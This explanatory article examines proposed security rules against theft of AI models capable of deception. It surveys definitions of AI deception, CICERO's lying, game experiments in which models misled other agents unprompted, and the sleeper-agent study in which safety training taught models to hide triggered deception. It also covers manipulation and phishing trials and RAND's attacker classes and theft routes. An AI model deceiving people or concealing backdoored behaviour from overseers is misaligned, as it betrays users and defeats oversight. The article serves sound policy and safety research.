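# Information-security requirements to prevent theft of AI models with deceptive capabilities

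## Model weights, deceptive capability and the proposed requirement

Information-security requirements for artificial intelligence are rules that require developers to protect their models against theft and tampering. Most such rules are based on the general power of the most advanced models, such as their possible use in building weapons or breaking into computer networks. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, gave a narrower reason. They surveyed AI systems that had learned to mislead people, and the remedies they suggested include a two-sentence proposal that the law require developers to protect such systems from theft.

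### What there is to steal

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are the model's weights. The constants it adds are called "biases", but writers on security count both as weights. Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions are good, so the final weights hold what the model has learned.

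*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading closed models. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics processors, describes the weights as the developer's accumulated investment in "compact, executable form". A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive.

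A thief who has the weights file needs two more things to use it, according to RAND. One is computing power to run the model, which the study estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, more employees know it, and an expert might work it out from the structure of the weights. Someone without the weights has to pay for the data, chips and research themselves.

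A stolen copy of the weights also lacks most of the safeguards that restrain the model. The developer filters inputs and outputs on its own servers, keeps logs and closes the accounts of abusers, but it cannot do any of this for a stolen copy. The copy does retain the model's training to refuse certain requests, such as one for a fraudulent email campaign, but this training is easy to undo. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites findings that retraining on relatively few examples is enough and leaves the model's abilities intact.

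A developer cannot recall a leaked or stolen copy of a model's weights. By 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. But as of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of outright theft.

### What counts as deception

Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of some outcome other than the truth. "Systematic" rules out accidents, so a chatbot that merely gets a date wrong has not deceived anyone. The other outcome might be winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating a body of text. The test is whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human. The system does not need to have beliefs or intentions of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems do.

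Their leading example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta had tried to make it honest by training it on a part of the data selected for truthfulness. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that England was convinced and the attack could go ahead. Most people would call that lying, but the definition also covers sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, and the repetition of common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis.

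Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey that is also called *AI Deception*, draw the line elsewhere. They borrow from the study of animal signals. At time *t* a sender emits a signal *Y<sub>t</sub>*; the receiver forms a belief *X<sub>t</sub>* and takes an action *A<sub>t</sub>*. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- *A<sub>t</sub>* brings the sender an actual or potential gain;
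- *A<sub>t</sub>* is a rational response to *X<sub>t</sub>*, at least for a receiver of limited rationality;
- *X<sub>t</sub>* is at odds with what the sender itself believes, though it need not be false.

Oddly, the last condition means that a system that is itself mistaken could deceive someone into believing the truth, which Park and colleagues would not count as deception. For a rule about theft, though, the condition that matters is the gain to the sender. A criminal who steals a model to run a fraud collects the money, and it is not obvious what the model gains. One could reply that the criminal's instructions become the model's objective, so whatever serves them counts as its gain. Chen and colleagues' wording allows this reading but does not settle the question. The 2023 definition avoids the problem because money is plainly an outcome other than the truth. This broader definition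 therefore suits a rule aimed at thieves better, but it also covers every chatbot that flatters its users.

Both definitions exclude hallucination, the fluent but false text that models produce when they lack the facts. Chen and colleagues attribute hallucination to a lack of ability, whereas deception tends to appear as abilities grow.

### Being able to deceive and tending to

A model's deceptive capability is its ability to systematically produce false beliefs in people, whether or not it tends to do so. Its deceptive propensity is its tendency to deceive without being instructed to. Experiments that measure one are often cited as evidence of the other.

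Park and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 played a game of hidden roles. As the killer, it eliminated other players and persuaded the survivors that it was innocent. Because the killer has to lie to win, the result shows that GPT-4 was capable of deception but does not show how it behaves when it hasn't been given such a role.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) set out to measure models' propensity to deceive. In their game, four AI agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food, worth two points to an agent who is there alone, one point each to a pair, and nothing to a larger group. An agent who enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and it is not instructed to mislead the others. Eight leading models each played the informed agent 49 times. In 73% of the 392 runs, the informed agent deceived the others,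 mostly by proposing the death room to another player or by keeping quiet while one headed there. The rate ranged from 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

Those figures need care because Casey and colleagues count silence as deception, which many definitions would not, and because their prompt tells the agents to maximise their scores and tells the informed one that its knowledge is secret. A model that treats the exercise as a game may also behave differently at work. However, when the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying which, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. For GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 90% of runs to none. Nobody had retrained the model between the two versions, so it was presumably just as able to deceive in the second, but the added information changed how often it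 did.

This is why capability matters more for a rule against theft. Whoever holds the weights can tell the model to lie and, if it refuses, train it until it complies. Casey and colleagues showed how large such changes can be, though they were making a model more honest. On an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), extra training for honesty cut deception from 86% of runs to 6%, and a method that nudges the model's internal signals towards honesty cut it to zero. Both methods require access to the weights, and someone with that access could very probably make a model more deceptive instead.

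*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the case for strategic deception in current models as only "weakly plausible", mainly because most studies prompt the model to deceive or strongly guide it towards deceit. This is a serious weakness in evidence about whether models will deceive of their own accord, but it matters much less for a security rule, because a thief would also prompt the model to deceive.

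### The proposal

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it was still a draft when Park and colleagues wrote their paper. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. It bans systems of unacceptable risk and sets special requirements for high-risk systems. Park and colleagues argued that any system capable of deception should by default be classed as high or unacceptable risk.

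For those at high risk they listed seven duties, taking Title III of the draft Act as their model. Developers would have to:

1. run a risk-management system and test regularly for deceptive behaviour;
2. give regulators technical documentation before deployment;
3. log the system's outputs, watch them for deception and report incidents;
4. flag potentially deceptive outputs to users;
5. design the system so that people can oversee it;
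6. build backup systems able to catch and correct deceptive behaviour;
7. secure the model against theft.

The entry for the last of these begins, "Adversaries may be interested in stealing models with deceptive capabilities." It then says that the law should require developers to adopt "rigorous information-security practices" to prevent theft, but gives no further detail.

The proposed requirement is broad. Park and colleagues reject an exemption for systems with a single narrow use because the research behind a game-player like CICERO can feed into later products and open-source models. Under a literal reading, a board-game program and practically every modern chatbot would need rigorous protection. The list does not distinguish between systems by how well they deceive or how much damage they could do.

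A journal version, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), appeared in *Patterns* the following May and moved the duties into a table. Its abstract calls for rules to assess the risks of deception, laws on transparency and more research, but does not mention theft. Security was a minor item in the proposal from the start, and nothing suggests that Park and colleagues meant it as a detailed scheme.

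### Theft and tampering

Computer security specialists sort attacks by what the victim loses. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on systems that use machine learning, gives the usual terms: an attack on confidentiality gains access to private information, an attack on integrity manipulates data or decisions, and an attack on availability takes the system down.

Theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality, and it is easy to miss because the developer's own copy still works as before. Tampering is a loss of integrity, because someone has changed the weights. Where deception is concerned, tampering is a separate danger from theft. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to deceive only when a particular trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with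 standard safety training methods. None of the methods worked, and one taught the models to hide the behaviour better. An intruder who planted such a trigger in a working model could do great harm without stealing anything.

Theft and alteration also require different defences. Checking a digital fingerprint of the file whenever the model starts reveals changes to the weights but does not prevent copying. To prevent copying, a developer needs encryption and tight limits on who can read the file. Most rules nevertheless cover both harms together, as does RAND's guide to controls, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, which refers to weights "stolen or altered". RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights.

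The draft Act focused more on tampering than on theft. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on AI in eye medicine, reprints the Act's recital on cybersecurity, which concerns attempts by malicious outsiders to alter AI systems' "use, behaviour, performance" or compromise their "security properties". The second phrase could cover theft, but the recital does not mention it. So although Park and colleagues took their list of duties from the draft, the concern with theft was largely their own addition.

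### What the two sentences leave open

Park and colleagues describe how people could use deceptive AI to commit fraud, tamper with elections and groom terrorists. They do not explain why someone would steal a model for these purposes when freely downloadable models can also write convincing lies.

The proposal uses the word "rigorous" without specifying whether a developer must stop a lone criminal or an intelligence service. Measures that keep out the first may barely delay the second. A year later, RAND's study defined five security levels, each tied to a class of attacker. Starace and colleagues have since proposed a scale based on deception itself, though only for research. It has four levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs, and the worst score on any of five measures of possible harm determines the level. They place CICERO at the second level, where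 researchers must isolate the code and log who gets access to it. At the fourth, only named and vetted people may see the full method, and outside auditors check the security.

Finally, someone has to set the security standard and check whether developers meet it. Under the 2023 list, regulators receive documentation and incident reports, but the entry on security mentions no regulator, auditor or penalty. It also gives no starting date, which matters because a model is worth stealing from the day its training ends, and that may be months before the public can use it. Starace and colleagues point out that the AI Act exempts research and development that takes place before a system goes on the market.

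## What a thief gains from a model that can deceive

Park and colleagues did not spell out the case for a special duty to protect models that can deceive. It needs four premises:

1. Deceptive capability is useful to criminals or hostile states.
2. They cannot get it as well, or as cheaply, some other way.
3. Stolen weights supply it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.
4. The harm that follows is large enough to justify the cost of protecting the weights.

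If any of these premises is false, deception gives no separate reason for the duty. Large experiments provide evidence about the usefulness premise, while the others depend more on records of misuse and on reasoning.

### How well models mislead people

Google DeepMind ran nine studies of manipulation, testing its Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and treats deception as one kind of manipulation.

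Each participant first gave a view from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, the question was whether to support a public policy, how to split an investment between a safe and a risky fictional fund, or which of two fictional dietary supplements to prefer. About a third of the participants then read cards arguing for one side. The rest chatted with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to win them over. In half of these chats, the researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises. In the other half, they told it not to invent information or deceive. Afterwards, the participants gave their view again and decided whether to back it with part of a small bonus payment.

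Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. On the investment question, 35% of those who started out on the other side switched after reading the cards, for odds of 0.54. After a chat with the manipulative version of Gemini, 65% switched, for odds of 1.87, so the ratio is about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean the chat worked no better than the cards.

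| Outcome | Instruction to Gemini | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Switched sides | Persuade without deceiving | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Put money behind the choice | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Put money behind the choice | Persuade without deceiving | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

The money figures for policy and health, and the 0.79, are too close to 1 to count as effects. The finance results are large, and they matter most for fraud. But telling the model to manipulate people added surprisingly little. On public policy, the instruction raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the two versions of Gemini changed about as many minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Health was the only topic on which the manipulative version changed clearly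 more minds than the restrained one.

The experiments are good evidence that the model can persuade, but weaker evidence that deceiving people makes it more persuasive. Even the restrained version was not fully honest, because it hid its goal. A fraudster has to deceive anyway, since no true account of a fraud would persuade the victim to pay. Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The studies also left out models that write material for someone else's influence campaign, which is how the Russian and Iranian operators described below used ChatGPT.

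Trials of political persuasion also support this. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to leading models for an average of seven minutes, some about a real petition and the others about a neutral subject. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The researchers tested eight strategies in the second study, from stirring emotion to helping people plan the act of signing. Lying was not among them, and all eight worked, raising the rate by 16.2 to 23.7 points.

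*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trial on immigration in which conversations with four models moved opinion by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. A conversation has obvious advantages over a short video, so this is a poor test of whether the models argue better than people. But it fairly represents a campaign's choice between model conversations and human videos, because a campaign can't hire a human to talk to every voter.

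All these participants had agreed to talk in return for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then instructed it to argue quietly against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, those users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. In votes on a ballot proposal, the open conversation was equivalent to a shift of 21 percentage points, and the eight weeks of stealth to a shift of about one point, which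 is within the margin of error.

The main reason was lack of opportunity. The researchers had picked a topic with many natural openings, but these proved too few, so they added economic news and suggested questions to the home page. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation in which basic income came up.

A propagandist who steals weights therefore gets a persuasive model but not its users, who stay with the developer. Someone who tampered with a popular chatbot would have an audience, which is one more reason to treat tampering separately from theft. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on subjects such as baseball. Those claims were easy to notice, and a subtler approach barely worked in their experiment.

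Fraud has to influence far fewer people than propaganda does, but each of them much more strongly. The fraudster makes first contact, usually through phishing, a fake message meant to extract money or a password. In spear phishing, he tailors the message to the recipient. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that a language model had written from people's public social media posts. Participants with moderate knowledge of phishing gave the AI-written emails an average realism rating of 4.17, against 3.77 for a comparison set. Emails that seemed more personal aroused less suspicion (a correlation of −0.49). These ratings don't show whether participants would have clicked on a link in the emails.

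*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a better test, which took place at a large university with 9,000 people. AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the university worked as well as those written by communications professionals. The paper also notes that writing personal messages this way can be far cheaper than the traditional method. Deceptive capability is therefore useful at least to fraudsters, who may care more about the price of each message than its quality.

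### What they can use instead

Akbulut, Hackenburg, Velez and their colleagues all used models that anyone could pay for or download. One of the two models behind Velez's chatbot was DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public. People can therefore already get the abilities that these trials measured without stealing weights, so a thief would have to gain something more to make the theft worthwhile.

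Ordinary accounts are the easiest substitute for a stolen model. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts it had closed. OpenAI does not serve Russia, so the Russians connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they ran a sham research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published was genuine research by these staff. The Russians used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

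According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. In one report, they described posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. Polish media picked it up, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. OpenAI called this the widest-reaching influence operation it had come across. The operation relied on impersonation and an old dispute over Bandera, and it is not clear that the operators needed a language model for anything except the report.

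An Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, including one with almost two million Facebook followers. The group used ChatGPT to polish the articles and the pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had been more than a shortcut, because a few years earlier such a group would have struggled to write prose that real outlets would print. The model helped with the deception, but the articles reached readers because established outlets printed them. The group also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which had no such outlet and drew few likes, views or replies.

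Other campaigns from 2026 look similar. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, describes two groups of probably Chinese accounts, one of which wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russian operation, again using VPNs, that centred on a supposed institute in Israel. The institute listed at least three of the Council's experts as affiliates, but none of them had heard of it.

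However, OpenAI can report only on people it catches using its service. An operator with a private model would not appear in its reports, so the reports cannot show that private models are rare. Still, several state-linked groups in the reports found a normal account good enough to work with.

Resold access is a second substitute. In November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other programs send requests to a model. Resellers buy or hijack accounts and sell access to them, so the developer misidentifies the customer. The NCSC was writing about break-ins to computer systems,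 so its evidence applies to deception only by analogy. But a market that serves hackers could serve fraudsters just as easily, and probably does.

The third substitute, open-weight models, poses the strongest challenge to the theft argument. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for such models, finds that they are rapidly catching up with closed ones. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* puts the gap at less than a year, citing Bengio and colleagues. It also suggests that the gap may matter in hacking, where the best closed models are learning to exploit software flaws as well as find them. The gap seems to matter less for persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier work by Hackenburg's group in which the number of facts in a model's replies mattered most, ahead of the model's size or any tailoring to the listener. A year-old model can supply plenty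 of factual claims, true or false. A group that wants a model closer to the frontier can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers.

On present evidence, a thief who wanted only to deceive people could get most of what he needed from models whose weights are free to download. Stealing a model could gain him more in future, for three reasons. First, a stronger model might be much better at frauds that run for months, where the liar has to keep his story straight across hundreds of messages. The trials covered only short text conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues list romance and companionship among the settings they did not study. Second, developers might stop releasing their best weights, and the free models would then fall further behind every year. Third, a future model might be far better at deceiving people than its predecessors, and a thief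 who had it even a few months early could do a lot of damage.

### Running the model in private

A thief who runs the weights on his own machines escapes the developer's refusals, logs, account bans and limits on retraining.

NTIA's *Public Safety*, a 2024 US government report, points out that people may get round a closed model's safeguards too. But they have to do so again with each request, and each failed attempt leaves a trace, whereas a thief has to remove the model's refusals only once.

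The loss of the logs probably matters more. OpenAI learned of the Peruvian affair because the operatives had typed their own account of it into ChatGPT. Linvill thinks the shortcut "helped get them caught". The exposure also led one of the outlets that had published the fake journalists to take down their author pages. If the operatives had written the same reports on a private machine, investigators would have had to work backwards from the published articles.

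Account bans are a weaker defence, because a banned user can return under another name, but they delay him and interrupt his work. A thief with a private copy has no account to ban, and he can retrain the model as often as he likes, for instance on a record of which messages got victims to pay. The developer's later fixes will not reach his copy.

A thief would need about 25 of the 80-gigabyte processors common in data centres just to hold the weights of a trillion-weight model and run it privately. A state can easily obtain that many. A criminal group would probably rent them, and the rental company could then see that a customer was running something large, though not necessarily what.

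| Route | Deceptive capability | Refusals | Developer sees the use | Developer can end it | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Best on public sale | In force | Yes | Yes | Only on the developer's terms |
| Resold access | Best on public sale | In force | Yes, under the wrong name | Yes, one account at a time | Little or none |
| Open-weight model | Less than a year behind | Removable | No | No | Unlimited |
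| Stolen weights | Best there is, perhaps unreleased | Removable | No | No | Unlimited |

Stolen weights give a thief the privacy and control that the argument requires, but so does a free open model. The last two rows differ only in ability. For deception, a thief therefore gains only the difference in ability between the best closed models and the best open ones, and that difference is all that securing closed weights protects.

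### Thieves who want to study deception

Some thieves might want to study a model more than use it. An intelligence service or a rival company could steal one to learn how it deceives people, or how its developer detects the deception.

Someone who has a model's weights can watch its internal signals while it lies, alter them and see what changes. Casey and colleagues did something like this when they nudged an open-weight model's signals towards honesty. Much of the basic science can therefore be done on open-weight models, without stealing anything. A stolen copy would add knowledge of one particular model, which is valuable mainly to someone who wants to exploit the version still in service. That person could search the copy at leisure for inputs that make it mislead its users, then try them on the original.

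The tools for detecting deception, such as monitoring programs, collections of test cases and notes on past failures, are usually separate from the weights, so a rule that protects only the weights would leave these tools exposed. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to read transcripts and flag manipulative tactics. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set of difficult ones it matched human labellers only 57% of the time. Someone with a private copy of a detector like this could keep testing messages against it until they learned what it misses, without the developer seeing the failed attempts.

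This danger is inferred from how detectors work. In phishing, at least, attackers may not need to steal a model. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* cites work in which existing automated filters were inadequate against emails that AI agents had reworded. Developers also publish some of the relevant knowledge for good reasons. According to King, Google DeepMind has released all the materials needed to repeat its manipulation studies so that others can test their own models. The same materials would help someone measure progress in making a model more manipulative.

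### Thieves whom the model deceives

A stolen model may also deceive the thief. This risk depends more on the model's propensity to deceive than on its capability, unlike the rest of the theft argument. Models in Casey and colleagues' game often misled the other players without being told to. It is very uncertain whether anything similar would happen in real work. If it did, a government that used a stolen model to write software or plan operations would face the same risk of being deceived as the developer, but without the developer's staff, monitoring tools or training records.

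Retraining might help the thief, since extra honesty training worked well on the open-weight model in that study. It might also fail, as safety training did against the hidden triggers in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, and a thief cannot know whether his copy contains such a trigger. A developer could in principle set a trap by planting a fault that appears only outside its own servers, but it would then have to trust that the fault would never appear in a legitimate copy.

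A stolen model that deceived the thief would also harm other people if it were running attacks on computer networks or advising an army. Because this risk does not depend on what the thief wants, it is a reason for security even if nobody steals a model in order to deceive. How much weight it deserves depends on whether models outside experiments deceive without being told to, and there is still little evidence that they do.

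### Known motives and inferred ones

Concern that models will be stolen for their general capability is easy to document. *AI Security Priorities* reports how more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked the most important tasks in AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets came first, and two tasks on hardware to protect weights came fourth and eighth. Several of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but the ranking came from the people they consulted. The descriptions of the top ten tasks do not mention deception.

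Evidence about actual thieves is much scarcer. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, so there was no confirmed thief whose motives could be examined. The 2026 influence campaigns show that states and people working for them want help deceiving the public, but not that anyone would break into a data centre to get it. Inferring that they would is doubtful because substitutes are easy to get. A group with the skill to steal a leading model could sell it, hold it to ransom or use it to find software flaws, and would probably earn more from any of these than from better phishing emails.

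The case for the proposed duty doesn't strictly depend on thieves wanting a model because it can deceive. Someone who steals a model for its programming ability also gets its ability to deceive, and may use that ability later or pass the model to others who will. But in that case, the thief gains the ability to deceive as a by-product of a theft that other rules already aim to prevent.

### Whether the harm justifies the cost

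The comparison can be written in one line. Let *C* be the yearly cost of a set of protections and Δ*p* the amount by which they lower the yearly chance of theft. Let *H<sub>s</sub>* be the harm that people would do by deception with the stolen model, and *H<sub>o</sub>* the harm that the same people would do with the best substitute. Protection pays for itself, on grounds of deception alone, if

Δ*p* × (*H<sub>s</sub>* − *H<sub>o</sub>*) > *C*.

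Suppose, for illustration, that protections cost $10 million a year and cut the chance of theft by two percentage points. To justify that expense, the stolen model would have to cause at least $500 million more harm than the free alternative. Total damage from AI-written fraud could be enormous without justifying the protections, because most of it would happen even without the theft.

Nobody can estimate these terms with much confidence. The evidence on substitutes suggests that *H<sub>s</sub>* − *H<sub>o</sub>* is small today and would grow if closed models pulled further ahead. *C* depends heavily on the attacker. A well-run company should take basic precautions against a lone criminal in any case. For defence against states, *AI Security Priorities* calls for public money to pay for measures that "individual companies cannot justify commercially". Google DeepMind has argued that society's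 own defences against manipulation make costly security unnecessary for this risk.

The answer also depends on the kind of model. The developer of a leading general model already has to guard against its use for hacking and weapons. The same security measures protect against theft of its ability to deceive, so guarding against deception too adds almost no expense. For a narrow system like CICERO, the *Diplomacy* player, deception would have to justify the entire expense by itself. Park and colleagues wanted their rule to cover such systems too, but the four premises support it least in these cases.

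## Who could steal model weights, and by what routes

How much security a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. Park and colleagues wrote only of "adversaries", but a year later RAND sorted possible attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Its researchers had interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, staff of leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

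### Five classes of attacker

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency could run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. The figures are rough upper limits.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking tools |
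| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Large hacking infrastructure, or existing access to the company |
| OC4 | Routine operations of the leading cyber powers | 100 | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 | Several years | $1 billion | Tools and access built up over decades |

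Each class can do whatever the classes below it can. OC3 groups ten-person criminal gangs with lone disgruntled employees, who have none of the gangs' money or tools but already have inside access. RAND scored each class by its most capable member for each task, so the OC3 scores overstate what most gangs or most employees could do.

The budgets also understate what states can do. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would cover little beyond their salaries. An OC4 operation is feasible on that budget because the agency already owns the tools. RAND makes the same point about the common practice of pricing an attack at what a newcomer would pay. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an agency that already has one can reuse it for far less.

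States do run operations on this scale. According to a press report that RAND cites, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. North Korea spends an estimated $400 million to $800 million a year on such operations. OC5 operations are rare even for the strongest states, and a company might never face one.

Fraudsters have the clearest use for a deceptive model, but they can mount OC3 operations at most. A state that mounted an OC4 or OC5 operation would more likely be after a model's general abilities. If deception were the only reason to secure models, protection against OC3 operations would probably be enough for most of today's models.

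### Thirty-eight routes

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Most are familiar to any security specialist, and attackers have used the vast majority against real organisations.

| Category | Routes | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses flaws in the company's software, whether known or newly found |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricks staff, guesses passwords or finds exposed ones, then widens the access |
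| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks the system that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a badly configured system, a forgotten copy or a weaker way in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks the software that trains and runs models, or copies a model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Taps lines, picks up stray signals or reaches machines that have no network connection |
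| Physical access | 7 | Gets to the machines in person, by stealth or by force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromises a supplier's equipment, code or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants employees, or obtains access that the company approves |

The categories have little in common, so strong defenses in one give little protection in another. For example, perfectly secure software would not stop a bribed engineer. Routes that look exotic can also be inexpensive. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give its owner full remote control of a device. The physical category includes armed break-ins and military takeover, which no company can be expected to resist by itself.

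One route is social engineering, which means tricking employees into giving up passwords or access, usually with a false message. In a university trial, AI-written phishing emails matched those written by professionals, so a model that is good at deceiving people could help someone steal a better model.

The experts scored every route for every class, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). A score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only commonplace security. A leading AI company should be harder to rob than that. On the other hand, a company may face many attempts. If each has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

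1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *q* at 5% and 20 attempts, that comes to 64%.

"Success" here means only that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights. A complete theft usually takes several steps, and each one lowers the odds. If four independent steps each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 6%. A high score for one route therefore does not mean that an attacker class can steal a model. A skilled attacker who fails at one step will try another way, and the higher classes' time and money help largely by making this possible.

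Some of the scores also deserve more confidence than others. The experts' estimates varied little for ordinary computer crime, such as guessing or cracking a password, but they disagreed widely about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a machine's stray radio signals. Most of them agreed that nobody really knows the right estimate for attacks that exploit flaws in the software used to train and run models. RAND treats this last uncertainty as a major concern in itself, because it undermines any assurance that a company gives about its defences.

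Eight of the 38 routes score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so only a company that worries about states needs to defend against them. The experts' estimates differed most for OC4 and OC5, because few people have seen such operations from the inside. The study assumes that the state is foreign and works in secret. A developer is in a much worse position if its own government is prepared to use legal or physical power to get the weights.

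The research ideas behind models are also at risk. A later RAND study applies the same five classes to these ideas and finds 44 routes for stealing them. The ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people.

### What is publicly known

Both leaks that RAND counted began with someone who had permission to hold the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. RAND puts giving weights to outsiders, even carefully chosen ones, in the last of its nine categories.

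The best-documented insider case at an AI company involved designs and software, not model weights. In March 2024, a US grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026. According to prosecutors, he copied files for about a year, and Google found out only months after most of the copying was over.

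Outsiders have also broken into technology companies. RAND cites intruders who were able to alter Google's source code, a case disclosed in 2010, and a gang called Lapsus$ that stole source code from Microsoft in 2022. In early 2023 a hacker entered an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, but did not get into the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its employees that spring, and the public learned of the breach from *The New York Times* more than a year later.

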